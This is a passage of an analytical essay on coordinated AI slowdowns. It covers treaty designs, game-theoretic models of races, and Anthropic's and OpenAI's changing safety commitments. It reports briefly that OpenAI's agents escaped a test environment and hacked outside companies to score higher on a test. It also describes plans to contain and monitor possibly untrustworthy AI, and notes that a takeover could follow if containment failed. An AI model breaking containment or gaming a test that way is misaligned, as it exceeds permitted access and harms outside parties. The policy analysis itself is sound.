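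### What will happen and what could happen

An agent that knows what it could do must still decide how much weight to give to what will actually happen. The standard example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), comes from the philosopher Holly Smith. A student asks Professor Procrastinate to review a paper before a job talk. The professor is free to agree and write the review, but if she agrees, she won't write it. The student will get a first-rate job offer if she agrees and writes the review, but no offer if she agrees and doesn't write it. If she declines, the student will get mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate offer.

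Possibilists think she should agree, because agreeing is part of the best series of acts she can perform. Actualists think she should decline, because declining would in fact turn out better than agreeing. Both views have awkward consequences. Possibilists have to tell her to agree even if her failure would be disastrous for the student. Actualists excuse her from helping just because she is unreliable. In extreme cases, actualists have to tell a murderer to kill one person today if he would otherwise freely choose to kill ten tomorrow.

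Securitists ask what the professor can ensure now. She should agree if some intention she could form today would lead her to write the review, and otherwise decline. Timmerman and Cohen, in *Actualism and possibilism*, instead propose two kinds of "ought". On their view, the professor morally ought to agree but practically ought to decline, because declining minimises the wrong she will do given her failings.

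### A version with two developers

Suppose that A and B must each decide whether to slow down. The best outcome is that both slow, the worst is that A slows alone, and the outcome where neither slows falls in between. A should therefore slow only if B will. This ranking is an assumption, since in Gan's model a leader that pauses alone and spends the time on safety research greatly reduces the risk. Suppose also that B will not slow down, whatever A does.

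An actualist would tell A to carry on and, perhaps surprisingly, so would an ordinary possibilist. Possibilists tell an agent to do whatever belongs to the best series of acts it can perform itself. B's slowing down is not one of A's acts, because A cannot make B slow down just by deciding that it should, whereas Professor Procrastinate can write the review herself.

A securitist would give the same advice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces securitism partly to the intuition that people should treat the parts of their own future that they cannot now secure as fixed, just as they would treat other people's future conduct. That comparison assumes that an agent should take other people's conduct as given, so the debate about Professor Procrastinate does not support telling A to act as if B will cooperate.

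Someone who thinks A should slow anyway has to apply possibilism to the pair, arguing that each should do its part because the best thing A and B could do is slow down together. This step needs a separate defence. If A and B already had a shared way of making decisions, the conduct of both would be up to the group, much as writing the review is up to the professor. Otherwise, the person has to show that individuals can have reasons to play their part in something a group could do but will not.

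Woodard (2003), in *Group-Based Reasons for Action*, argues that group-based reasons sometimes exist even when the other members of the group are unwilling to cooperate. But other reasons can outweigh them, and here A would bring about the worst outcome by slowing alone. Goodin, in *Excused by the unwillingness of others?*, argues more modestly that B's unwillingness excuses A only if A is genuinely willing to do its part if B does the same, so if both are unwilling, neither can use the other as an excuse. This seems the more plausible demand on a developer, as it requires A to be ready to slow if B will, but not to slow alone.

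So far A could only slow down or keep racing. Suppose it can also offer to slow down if B agrees to do the same. An actualist then has to ask how B would respond to the offer, which may differ from what B would do if A said nothing. For illustration, assume that a joint slowdown would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 30 percentage points compared with racing, and that A slowing down alone would increase it by 10. If B has a 10% chance of following A, slowing down without an agreement raises the expected risk by 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6 points.

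Now suppose that making the offer adds 1 point of risk, perhaps because the talks distract A from its safety work. If B has the same 10% chance of accepting, and would keep its word, the offer lowers expected risk by 0.1 × 30 − 1 = 2 points. A should therefore make the offer, even though B will probably refuse and A would be wrong to slow down alone.

The offer also brings back Professor Procrastinate's problem in its original form, because A might sign an agreement and later break it. A possibilist would tell A to sign and comply if that is the best course open to it. An actualist would tell A not to sign if it would cheat and cheating would be worse than no agreement. A securitist would ask whether A can now ensure that it will comply, such as by giving outside inspectors access to its data centres. Gilabert suggests something similar for a party leader who fears that power will corrupt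 her. She might step down for now and work to change the party's rules so that corruption becomes less tempting.

"B will not cooperate" may mean only that B will carry on if A does nothing or slows down without an agreement. A then cannot choose a joint slowdown today, but it can still open talks, make a conditional offer or help develop a way to check compliance. These steps would be useless for reaching a joint slowdown only if B would carry on no matter which of them A took. That is a much stronger claim, and B's present conduct is weak evidence for it if nobody has yet made B an offer that B could check was being kept.

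## Coordinated slowdowns

Two AI companies that agree to slow down still have to decide what that means. They might limit the size of their training runs, the abilities of the finished systems, or how soon one generation of AI may help build the next. They also have to decide who else must join and what would end the agreement. Researchers have drafted detailed answers to these questions since 2023. In 2026 employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help make a slowdown possible.

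### Who slows down

A developer that is ahead can slow down on its own. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead". The developer uses its lead to do safety work, then speeds up again before its rivals catch up. The size of the lead limits how long this can last. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, it might have about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A developer can also drop out of the race and stop for as long as it likes, but its competitors will carry on.

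Companies sometimes pause briefly for their own reasons. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause model training.

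Domestic rules bind every company in a country, so none of them loses ground to a local competitor by obeying. Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about such rules because governments already make companies prove that aircraft and nuclear plants are safe. The US government has also restricted who can use some AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of another. However, these restrictions don't prevent a company from continuing to develop a system that it may not release.

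Only an international agreement could end a race between countries, but no world government exists to enforce one. Scher and colleagues expect that a deal between the United States and China, with no enforcement elsewhere, would last only until the next closest country caught up, probably within a couple of years. According to Carlsmith, a coalition could use both benefits and threats to bring in reluctant countries, although threats increase the risk of war.

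### Why a slowdown needs rules for resuming

Carlsmith argues that a workable regime needs both "red-lighting", which is stopping dangerous development, and "green-lighting", which is approving the next step once it is safe enough. He thinks it is usually a mistake to design the stop first and leave the restart for later.

One reason is that researchers need AI systems to study, and increasingly to do some of the work, to turn the extra time into better safety methods. Another is that a pause will probably not last decades. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rogue developer with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would match the leader's performance in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Progress would probably be slower during a pause,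 since fewer people and chips would be working on it. Still, he considers a pause of a few years much more achievable than one of several decades.

He would therefore check safety at each new level of capability and keep the checks in place afterwards, rather than rely on a single long pause, after which the race might resume as before.

Approving the next step is much harder between countries than within one. A US company can show its safety evidence to a US regulator that does not compete with it. If an international body reviewed the evidence instead, some of its staff might be Chinese or secretly working for China, and the evidence might contain the methods the United States most wants to protect. The leading country could share its methods with everyone, but would give up much of its lead.

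Someone who thinks the next generation of AI is extremely dangerous might answer that these complications can wait and that everyone should stop. Carlsmith accepts that this could be right. A total halt is easier to explain and draft. But it gives governments less reason to join, since they would be giving up the technology's benefits with no agreed way to get them back.

### A treaty to halt development

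The draft *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, modelled partly on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Scher and colleagues at MIRI later produced the most detailed design for a halt. They wrote out the articles of such an agreement with specific numbers, which they describe as best guesses.

Its aim is to prevent artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as any AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The main limits apply to training, and the unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on a computer:

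- No one may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Anyone who wants to use between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs written approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only training methods on an approved list.
- Anyone may train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without permission.
- No one may use more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further.

These limits are tight. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for its V3 model, which was near the state of the art in August 2025. The team would prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can confidently predict a system's abilities before training it. The limits therefore apply to computing power, which inspectors can measure.

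Counting training compute requires knowing where the chips are. Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into a declared facility open to inspection. Owners could keep their chips and use them to run existing models. The 16-chip cut-off follows from the training limits. A cluster of that size would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP but two years to reach 10²⁴, so breaking the ban with a small hidden cluster would be slow.

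This works only if training does not become much more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, it would fall a hundredfold in about 4.2 years, and a week of training on 16 chips could then produce a model that now requires the largest permitted training run. The draft agreement therefore also restricts research that improves training methods, leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to check. The team admits that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea. They hope to limit the damage with exemptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine, and they estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden work.

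The halt also has to come early enough, because if developers have already built AI that can automate much of AI research, someone could use it to find more efficient algorithms on chips that are officially just running old models. Governments would then have to control the use of AI as well as its training. The draft dates from November 2025, and by July 2026 employees of the leading companies were asking for ways to pace "automated AI development", so a treaty signed now might already need those broader controls.

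Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions, including years of success in alignment research, expert consensus on the methods, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. They do not say how anyone would decide whether these conditions hold. The United States and China would be the only initial members of the agreement's governing council, and either could block a higher training limit. A halt could therefore last for decades because one of them was unsatisfied or preferred the status quo.

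The team accepts that the political will for all this does not exist. It proposes starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding the more demanding parts later.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project proposes that AI development continue, but much more slowly. In its scenario *AI 2040*, the US and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They reach an agreement in 2029, let AI improve up to a limit that rises over time, pause in 2035 and resume in 2040. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the goal was to spread development over perhaps a decade "as opposed to just a single year".

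Daniel Kokotajlo set out the plan's four principles in the interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). The first is to buy time by preventing an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. The second is for companies to publish nearly everything about how they train their models, and the third is to let other companies and countries catch up with the leaders. The fourth is that governments should be able to undo the growth in computing power if the deal collapses.

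Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains how the agreement is supposed to work. Its writer, Scott Alexander, is not neutral, since he helped write the scenario. The two governments first take joint control of the new AI chip supply and track down existing chips. They then move the chips to licensed data centres that each side's auditors can inspect. Private companies continue to train and sell AI there, and both countries raise the limit on capabilities at the same time. Alexander reports an estimate that the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. A secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

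In 2035 the two governments pause AI development once systems roughly match the best human experts. They use these systems, which they may not fully trust, to work on alignment and many other problems. Guards and strict limits on outgoing data keep the systems inside their data centres, while other companies' AI monitors them and reports anything suspicious to humans. Alexander says these precautions would not contain a superintelligence, which is why the pause comes before that level.

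Around 2040, once the governments are very confident in the results, they give aligned AI the final say over matters such as the use of nuclear weapons, while humans keep control of everyday policy. Superintelligence follows soon after in the scenario, but Alexander says this timing is mainly for the sake of the story. If the AI systems advised waiting until 2100, he would wait. The plan also allows the 2035 pause to continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved.

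A permanent pause would avoid the danger of building expert-level AI. But the AI Futures Project expects such a pause to collapse and worries that it would give secret projects more time to succeed, according to *Executive summary*, a blog post about the plan by hardlyworking1. Kokotajlo also doubts that human researchers could solve alignment in a decade without help. He thinks a very large number of fast, trustworthy AI researchers might do it in a few years.

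The choice between Plan A and the MIRI treaty therefore depends largely on how long an agreement can last. If it can last for decades, there is little reason to accept the danger of training expert-level AI early. If it will probably fail within ten years, a total halt may use up that time and leave researchers without the tools they needed. However, Plan A relies on containing possibly hostile systems for years, which is a serious weakness because a failure could cause the takeover that the agreement was meant to prevent.

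Even with the slowdown, the economy in this scenario roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans still have paid work by the mid-2030s. The scenario also assumes that American leaders make consistently good decisions, while everyone else behaves realistically.

### Deciding when the limits end

Earlier international agreements offer little guidance on how to end an agreement once it has achieved its goal. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined the exit terms of eight arrangements, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Paris Agreement and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. None sets out conditions under which the parties would declare the goal achieved and end the treaty. Most of the terms deal with a country that wants to leave early.

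Finke assumes that NATO members and China have signed an agreement capping training computation, and asks what should trigger raising the cap. He judges each possible trigger by four standards. The most important is how accurately it tracks the real danger. The others are how much freedom it leaves each country, how easily everyone can verify it, and whether earlier treaties have used something similar.

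| Trigger for relaxing the cap | Accuracy | National freedom | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

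Setting a fixed end date for the cap is simple, but the cap would then expire whether or not AI has become safer, and companies that expect this can spend the final months preparing to race. Lifting the cap after a period without incidents is open to sabotage, since someone who wants to keep it could cause an incident. Such a period would also be weak evidence of what would happen without the cap.

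Progress in safety is rated highest for accuracy, but there is no agreed way to measure it. Finke discusses a test in which paid testers tried to make an AI system produce harmful output. After 3,000 hours, none had succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have raised its cap too soon.

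Finke therefore recommends postponing the question. The cap would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. These would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the cap for two years or let it end. A country could also withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events. Finke chose four months by imagining that a country outside the agreement suddenly obtains enough chips to compete. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so the signatories would be free to respond by the time that country was ready.

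This design gives a lot of power to a government that wants the race to resume. Such a government can reject every proposed condition, refuse an extension and wait for the cap to expire. But under the MIRI draft, a disagreement between the United States and China leaves the restrictions in place. For anyone who takes a risk limit seriously, the MIRI default seems safer, since governments can lift a halt that has lasted too long but cannot undo a catastrophe. Finke's best counterargument is that governments are less likely to sign an agreement they cannot leave, and more likely to break it if they do sign.

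### Calls to pace or prohibit development

On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. It launched with 1,134 signatories, including chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories argued that companies and countries might need more time to deal with new risks, but that competition kept each of them from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to "support an international effort" to create the "technical and governance tools" to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

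The letter asks for the means to slow down later. *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, from The Decoder, points out that the signatories did not call for a stop or a pause. The blogger thezvi reads the letter the same way in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* and strongly supports it. The modest wording probably helps explain how so many people at competing companies could sign, but it also makes their signatures weak evidence of support for any particular slowdown.

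In early September, a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) asked the companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, without waiting for the federal government, and to let third parties verify it. The signatories said this should not replace government action, which they expected to move more slowly than the technology.

Some company heads have also spoken in favour of going more slowly. Finke notes that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind agreed on this in a dialogue at the 2026 World Economic Forum, but worried that an international agreement might not be feasible. Axios reported that after the break-in by OpenAI's agents, Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society had time to prepare. Even when companies generally want to slow down, each is still left waiting for the others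 to do so.

Kokotajlo suggests a domestic rule that could begin sooner. As Rodriguez and Cox summarize it, a government might require companies to use 80% of their computing power for customers and only 20% for research and development. This would slow work on new models without taking existing ones away from the public. The limit would be loose, since the 20% would grow as companies added chips. The rule would also need an international agreement before long, because the US leads China by around seven months, by Finke's estimate.

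Others would prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. Scher and colleagues cite a statement from late 2025 calling for such a ban, signed by tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and other people. The ban would make a halt the default and require a case for resuming, whereas the July letter leaves the present race as the default and calls only for the ability to interrupt it.

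### Applying the risk limit to a slowdown

A slowdown has to meet the same limit as the options it would replace, and its risk includes the risk that it fails. Let h be the chance that an agreement holds for as long as necessary, s the risk of catastrophe if it holds, and c the risk if it collapses. The total risk is then

hs + (1 − h)c.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk is 10% if the agreement holds (s) and 80% if it collapses (c). The 80% is slightly worse than the AI Futures Project's 75% for full-speed development because the race would resume with more computing power. The agreement is then less risky than the domestic safety-case regime, which has a 40% risk, only if it has at least a 57% chance of holding. If safety research made good progress before the collapse, c would be lower and the agreement would not need as high a chance of holding.

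Meeting a 1% limit is far harder. Even if a successful agreement removed all the risk (s = 0) and a failed one returned the world to a 75% risk, the chance of failure could be no more than about 1.3%. The treaties in Finke's survey don't justify that much confidence. The United States left the treaty on anti-missile defences in 2002, North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Russia suspended its participation in its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States before the treaty expired. An agreement to slow AI could be much better than a race and still exceed the risk limit that led people to look for an alternative.

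The formula also leaves out harm that a slowdown might do even if it succeeds.

### Concentrated power

Someone has to decide which AI development may go ahead. Carlsmith does not worry much about this within a single country, because a regulator can approve a technology without controlling it, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does when it certifies aircraft it did not build. Rival countries have no comparable neutral body, so he fears a single joint project or a dominant enforcer, which would both approve advanced AI and own it. Restrictions on research add to the danger, since Carlsmith thinks a government would need frightening surveillance powers to be sure nobody was secretly improving algorithms.

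Scher and colleagues reply that the race is a greater threat to freedom. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the world's most powerful technology. A halt would prevent that and give societies time to prepare. They also propose keeping the new powers narrow and putting them under the control of several countries.

This is a good answer to someone who would prefer an unrestrained race. It is less convincing against someone who prefers domestic regulation, which could also restrain the companies without giving the United States and China a veto over large training runs everywhere. Plan A is meant to reduce this problem by letting each country regulate its own companies and by spreading advanced AI among many of them. A drawback of the plan's openness is that anyone with hidden chips can use the methods that companies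 publish.

Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies and adding sunset clauses, so that the powers to enforce a slowdown expire unless governments renew them. But if the powers expire on a fixed date, the slowdown may end before AI is safe.

### Ground lost to rivals

A country that slows down may lose its lead to a less careful one, or to an authoritarian government that uses AI to dominate others. Carlsmith thinks that some people who work on AI safety have been too quick to dismiss this risk. An agreement could in principle preserve each country's relative position, but he expects many real agreements to reduce or eliminate the leading country's advantage.

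Under Plan A, that loss is partly deliberate. Astral Codex Ten explains that China has a reason to accept the agreement because an enforced tie would be better than its current position behind the US. American critics are therefore likely to object most to the same concession that makes the deal attractive to China.

One reply is that a lead is worth little if the leader cannot control what it builds. This is much more persuasive to someone who thinks an AI takeover is likely than to someone who puts the risk at 1% and fears permanent dictatorship. A more practical reply, which Kokotajlo gives in Rodriguez and Cox, is that much Chinese progress builds on American progress, so slowing US companies would slow Chinese ones too. If he is right, the United States could slow down alone for somewhat longer than the size of its lead suggests. For countries outside an agreement, Scher and colleagues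 propose denying them AI chips and the equipment to make them, then imposing sanctions, and as a last resort disrupting their projects.

### A sudden jump at the end

While companies hold back, they may accumulate chips and ideas that they could use all at once if the agreement ended. People who work on AI call this an overhang. Kokotajlo estimates that after a failed agreement, developers might race with ten or even a hundred times the computing power they would have had without the agreement. Safety researchers would get more time before the race but less during it, when the most dangerous systems would appear.

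Plan A's remedy is for governments to destroy the data centres built since the agreement began. That could return computing power to roughly its old level if both sides actually did this during a crisis, but it would not erase what researchers had learned. The rising ceiling should also help, because it would keep the gap between the AI that people use and the AI that companies could build smaller than under a complete halt.

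The MIRI team considered shutting down existing chips and the factories that make them. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others plenty of time to intervene. The team instead chose to let people keep the benefits of present-day AI, and accepted a shorter warning as long as inspection and enforcement were strong. Finke would raise the cap gradually, which avoids a jump if an agreement succeeds but not if it suddenly collapses.

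### Political backlash

Carlsmith warns that a badly designed slowdown could turn people against AI safety without making anyone safer. Semafor has already reported criticism of Plan A from people who want AI to advance quickly and reject the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity.

Smaller companies may also object, since large ones can more easily afford outside tests and safety assessments. Legislators could partly address this objection by applying the costly rules only to the most powerful models and by leaving the decisions to people who are not paid by the large companies.

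Supporters also try to limit what the public would give up. The MIRI draft leaves existing AI in use, and Plan A would pay every citizen a share of the wealth that AI creates. Under both proposals, people would still have to give up a lot to prevent a disaster they have never seen. If the slowdown worked, opponents could say the disaster would never have happened. A government that can point to failed safety tests or real incidents will find it easier to defend a slowdown than one that relies on forecasts.

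## Conditional commitments

A company that refuses to slow down alone can still promise to slow down under stated conditions. Such a promise requires no immediate change, so it is far easier to obtain than a pause, but also easier to make insincerely. The promise can be reciprocal, meaning the developer will slow down if others do, or danger-triggered, meaning it will slow down if a particular danger appears, for example if tests show that its model could help someone build a biological weapon. A danger-triggered promise may require the developer to stop while its rivals carry on.

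### Assurance contracts

Careless wording can make a reciprocal promise useless. Suppose company A promises to slow down once company B has slowed down, and B promises the same about A. Both can keep racing indefinitely without breaking their promises, because each is waiting for the other to slow down first.

An assurance contract avoids this problem by making the commitment conditional on the number of signatures. The organiser sets out what signatories must do, how many of them the contract needs, and usually a deadline. The contract binds all signatories at once if enough people sign in time, and otherwise binds nobody. In many crowdfunding campaigns, for example, backers pay only if the campaign reaches its target.

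A company that wants a joint slowdown but fears slowing down alone can safely sign a conditional commitment, because its signature has no effect until enough rivals have signed too. But once everyone has slowed down, a signatory might easily win the race by secretly carrying on, and the commitment does nothing to reduce that temptation. A court can punish a business that breaks an ordinary contract, but no court could reliably punish a government that breaks its commitment.

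The organiser also has to decide how many signatures are enough. Suppose there are seven leading companies and each has an independent 80% chance of signing. A contract that needs all seven has only a 21% chance of taking effect, while one that needs any five has an 85% chance. The lower threshold stops a single company from blocking the slowdown, but it leaves up to two competitors free to race, which gives every company a reason not to sign.

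### A race between two countries

How much a promise can achieve depends on what each side would do if it trusted the other. In Carlsmith's example, two countries could rush to build superintelligence. One country thinks the chance of extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first and 60% if its rival does. If neither rushes, the eventual chance of extinction is 10%.

Call the countries A and B, and take A's point of view. Let extinction be worth 0 and a world order led by A be worth 1. A shared order is worth m, and an order led by B is worth v. The expected values for A are then:

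- Both wait: 0.9 × m
- A rushes and B waits: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
- A waits and B rushes: 0.4 × v

If B waits, A does better by waiting too whenever 0.9m is more than 0.5, or m is above about 0.56. So A can prefer waiting even if it values a shared order at little more than half as much as its own, because not waiting adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk.

If B rushes and A expects to win, A should rush too. Rushing is worth 0.5 to A, and waiting is worth at most 0.4, even if A likes B's order as much as its own.

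In practice, A does not know what B will do. Suppose m = 0.8 and v = 0.3, that A would win any race, and that B keeps a promise to wait with probability p. Rushing is worth 0.5 to A whatever B does. Waiting is worth 0.72 if B keeps its word and 0.12 if it does not, so A should wait only if

0.72p + 0.12(1 − p) > 0.5,

which requires p to be above about 0.63.

This threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If A values a shared order at 0.6 instead of 0.8, it needs to be about 90% sure of B. If waiting reduces the risk of extinction only to 30%, because researchers make poor use of the extra time, A needs to be about 86% sure. But if A has only an even chance of winning a race, the threshold falls to about 46%, because racing is then worth less. Doubt about who would win can make an agreement easier to reach.

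### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides would rather wait together than rush together, yet each does better by rushing, whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, each side wants to wait if the other waits and to rush if the other rushes. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them could leave and catch a hare alone.

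Carlsmith's numbers can produce either game. The table gives A's expected values when a race would be even and v = 0.3. The columns differ only in how much A values a shared order.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma (m = 0.5) | Stag hunt (m = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| A rushes, B waits | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both rush | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| A waits, B rushes | 0.12 | 0.12 |

If m is below about 0.34, A prefers even a race over a joint slowdown, so there is no deal that a promise could support.

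Axios described the position of the AI companies in 2026 as "the classic prisoner's dilemma", because everyone might be safer slowing down together but anyone who slows alone risks defeat. That description fits both columns of the table, since slowing alone is also the worst outcome in a stag hunt. The games differ in what a company would do if it were sure that its rivals had slowed down, and the companies' complaints about competitive pressure don't show what it would do.

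Carlsmith thinks people too readily assume that AI competition is a prisoner's dilemma, and that this assumption can be self-fulfilling. In a stag hunt, a government that announces that its rival is bound to cheat gives the rival a good reason to race. He does not claim that the real situation is a stag hunt.

He also describes a case in which each country should slow down whatever the other does. This can happen if a second country's rush adds to the danger from the first, since each country's attempt to control superintelligence can fail separately. With the values in the table, though, A would prefer to stand aside and let B win only if a race between them carried an extinction risk above about 82%, and few governments are likely to believe the risk is that high.

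### What a promise changes

In the stag hunt, a promise to wait is enough if both sides believe it. Once A expects B to wait, waiting is worth 0.72 to A and rushing only 0.50, so A has no reason to break its promise.

B has reason to doubt the promise. Even a country that intends to race would like its rival to wait, because racing alone is worth 0.50 and racing against a rival only 0.31. An insincere government would therefore make the same promise as a sincere one. A step that only a sincere government would want to take, such as letting foreign inspectors into its data centres, is better evidence than a promise.

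In the prisoner's dilemma, A gains 0.05 by cheating even when B is certain to wait. An assurance contract can get both countries to sign, but both then have a reason to cheat. A promise to wait for as long as the other side waits does better, provided each side can find out what the other is doing. With the values in the table, A loses by cheating if B has more than about a 26% chance of catching A's secret advance early enough to resume and make the race even. Even fairly unreliable monitoring could therefore sustain the agreement, as long as it detects cheating in time.

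Even if both sides kept their word, the 10% chance of extinction in Carlsmith's example would still exceed the illustrative 1% limit.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

The best-known early promise of this kind is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter. The company said it worried that the last stage of development towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become a race without time for safety precautions. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

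The idea is good because a leader that fears being overtaken has little time for safety work, and a follower that promises to stop competing gives it more. OpenAI also asked for nothing in return for its promise, so it did not have to wait for anyone else to sign.

But OpenAI itself would judge whether both parts of the condition were met. Companies disagree about what counts as safety-conscious, and a company that is losing a race has an incentive to find fault with the winner. The Charter also gave rivals no way to show that the condition had been met. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* nevertheless listed the clause among the features of the company's structure that aligned its incentives with a good outcome.

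In April, Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside in this way. In June, according to Axios, Anthropic warned that AI might be approaching the ability to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. If both reports are right, OpenAI gave up the promise at about the time the condition that would trigger it was becoming plausible.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

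Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each level would need. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The company wrote, in a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind.

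The company kept that promise through several revisions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk below acceptable levels. In effect, Anthropic committed to a risk limit regardless of what its competitors did.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, justifies this by arguing that total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company also cited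 "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

One would expect this difficulty from the two-country example. A company that promises to stop regardless of what its rivals do has promised to accept the outcome in which it waits and they rush. Still, stopping alone is not always so bad, as Gan's model suggested. Anthropic also acknowledges that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", which means it withdrew the promise before its rivals' conduct forced the choice.

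The change damaged trust in promises of this kind. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and he asks why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not keep. Participants in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, disagreed about whether the company had ever bound itself. One wrote that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression that it had. Another replied that its employees had said on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound them.

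The older documents support the critics' account of what Anthropic promised. But the company could always rewrite its policy, and under the current version its board approves changes after consulting a trust that helps govern the company. A promise that a company can amend is mainly a statement of its present intentions. Changing it causes some embarrassment, but that did not stop Anthropic from changing its policy in 2026.

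### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic replaced the old commitment partly with promises that depend on what its competitors do. These promises concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

- **If Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If it has such a model or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
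- **If every relevant competitor is careful.** If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will match or exceed their precautions and delay until it can.
- **If one competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt the safeguard at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

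Neither promise to delay applies in the most likely situation, where several companies are close together and at least one has weak safeguards. Anthropic is then not clearly ahead, and its competitors are not all careful. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The promise about careful competitors also requires all of them to act first, so it doesn't apply if even one company is careless.

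Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to know whether these conditions hold. It also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and it confirmed in an April note (Anthropic, 2026) that it remains free to do so. But any company is free to pause without a policy, and a rival cannot plan around that freedom.

### A trigger that is hard to recognise

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how difficult it is to write a usable trigger. A company meets it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI capabilities advance at double the previous pace for reasons that plausibly have much to do with automation.

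"Double" here means as much progress in one year as would otherwise take two. If ordinary progress multiplies effective scale by 9 in a year, double the pace multiplies it by 81. The definition also requires that continuing the trend seem likely to bring still greater acceleration. But Anthropic has to compare the observed pace with the pace it would expect if AI contributed little to the research, and nobody can observe that second pace. The company revised the definition in April and again in July 2026, and said that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

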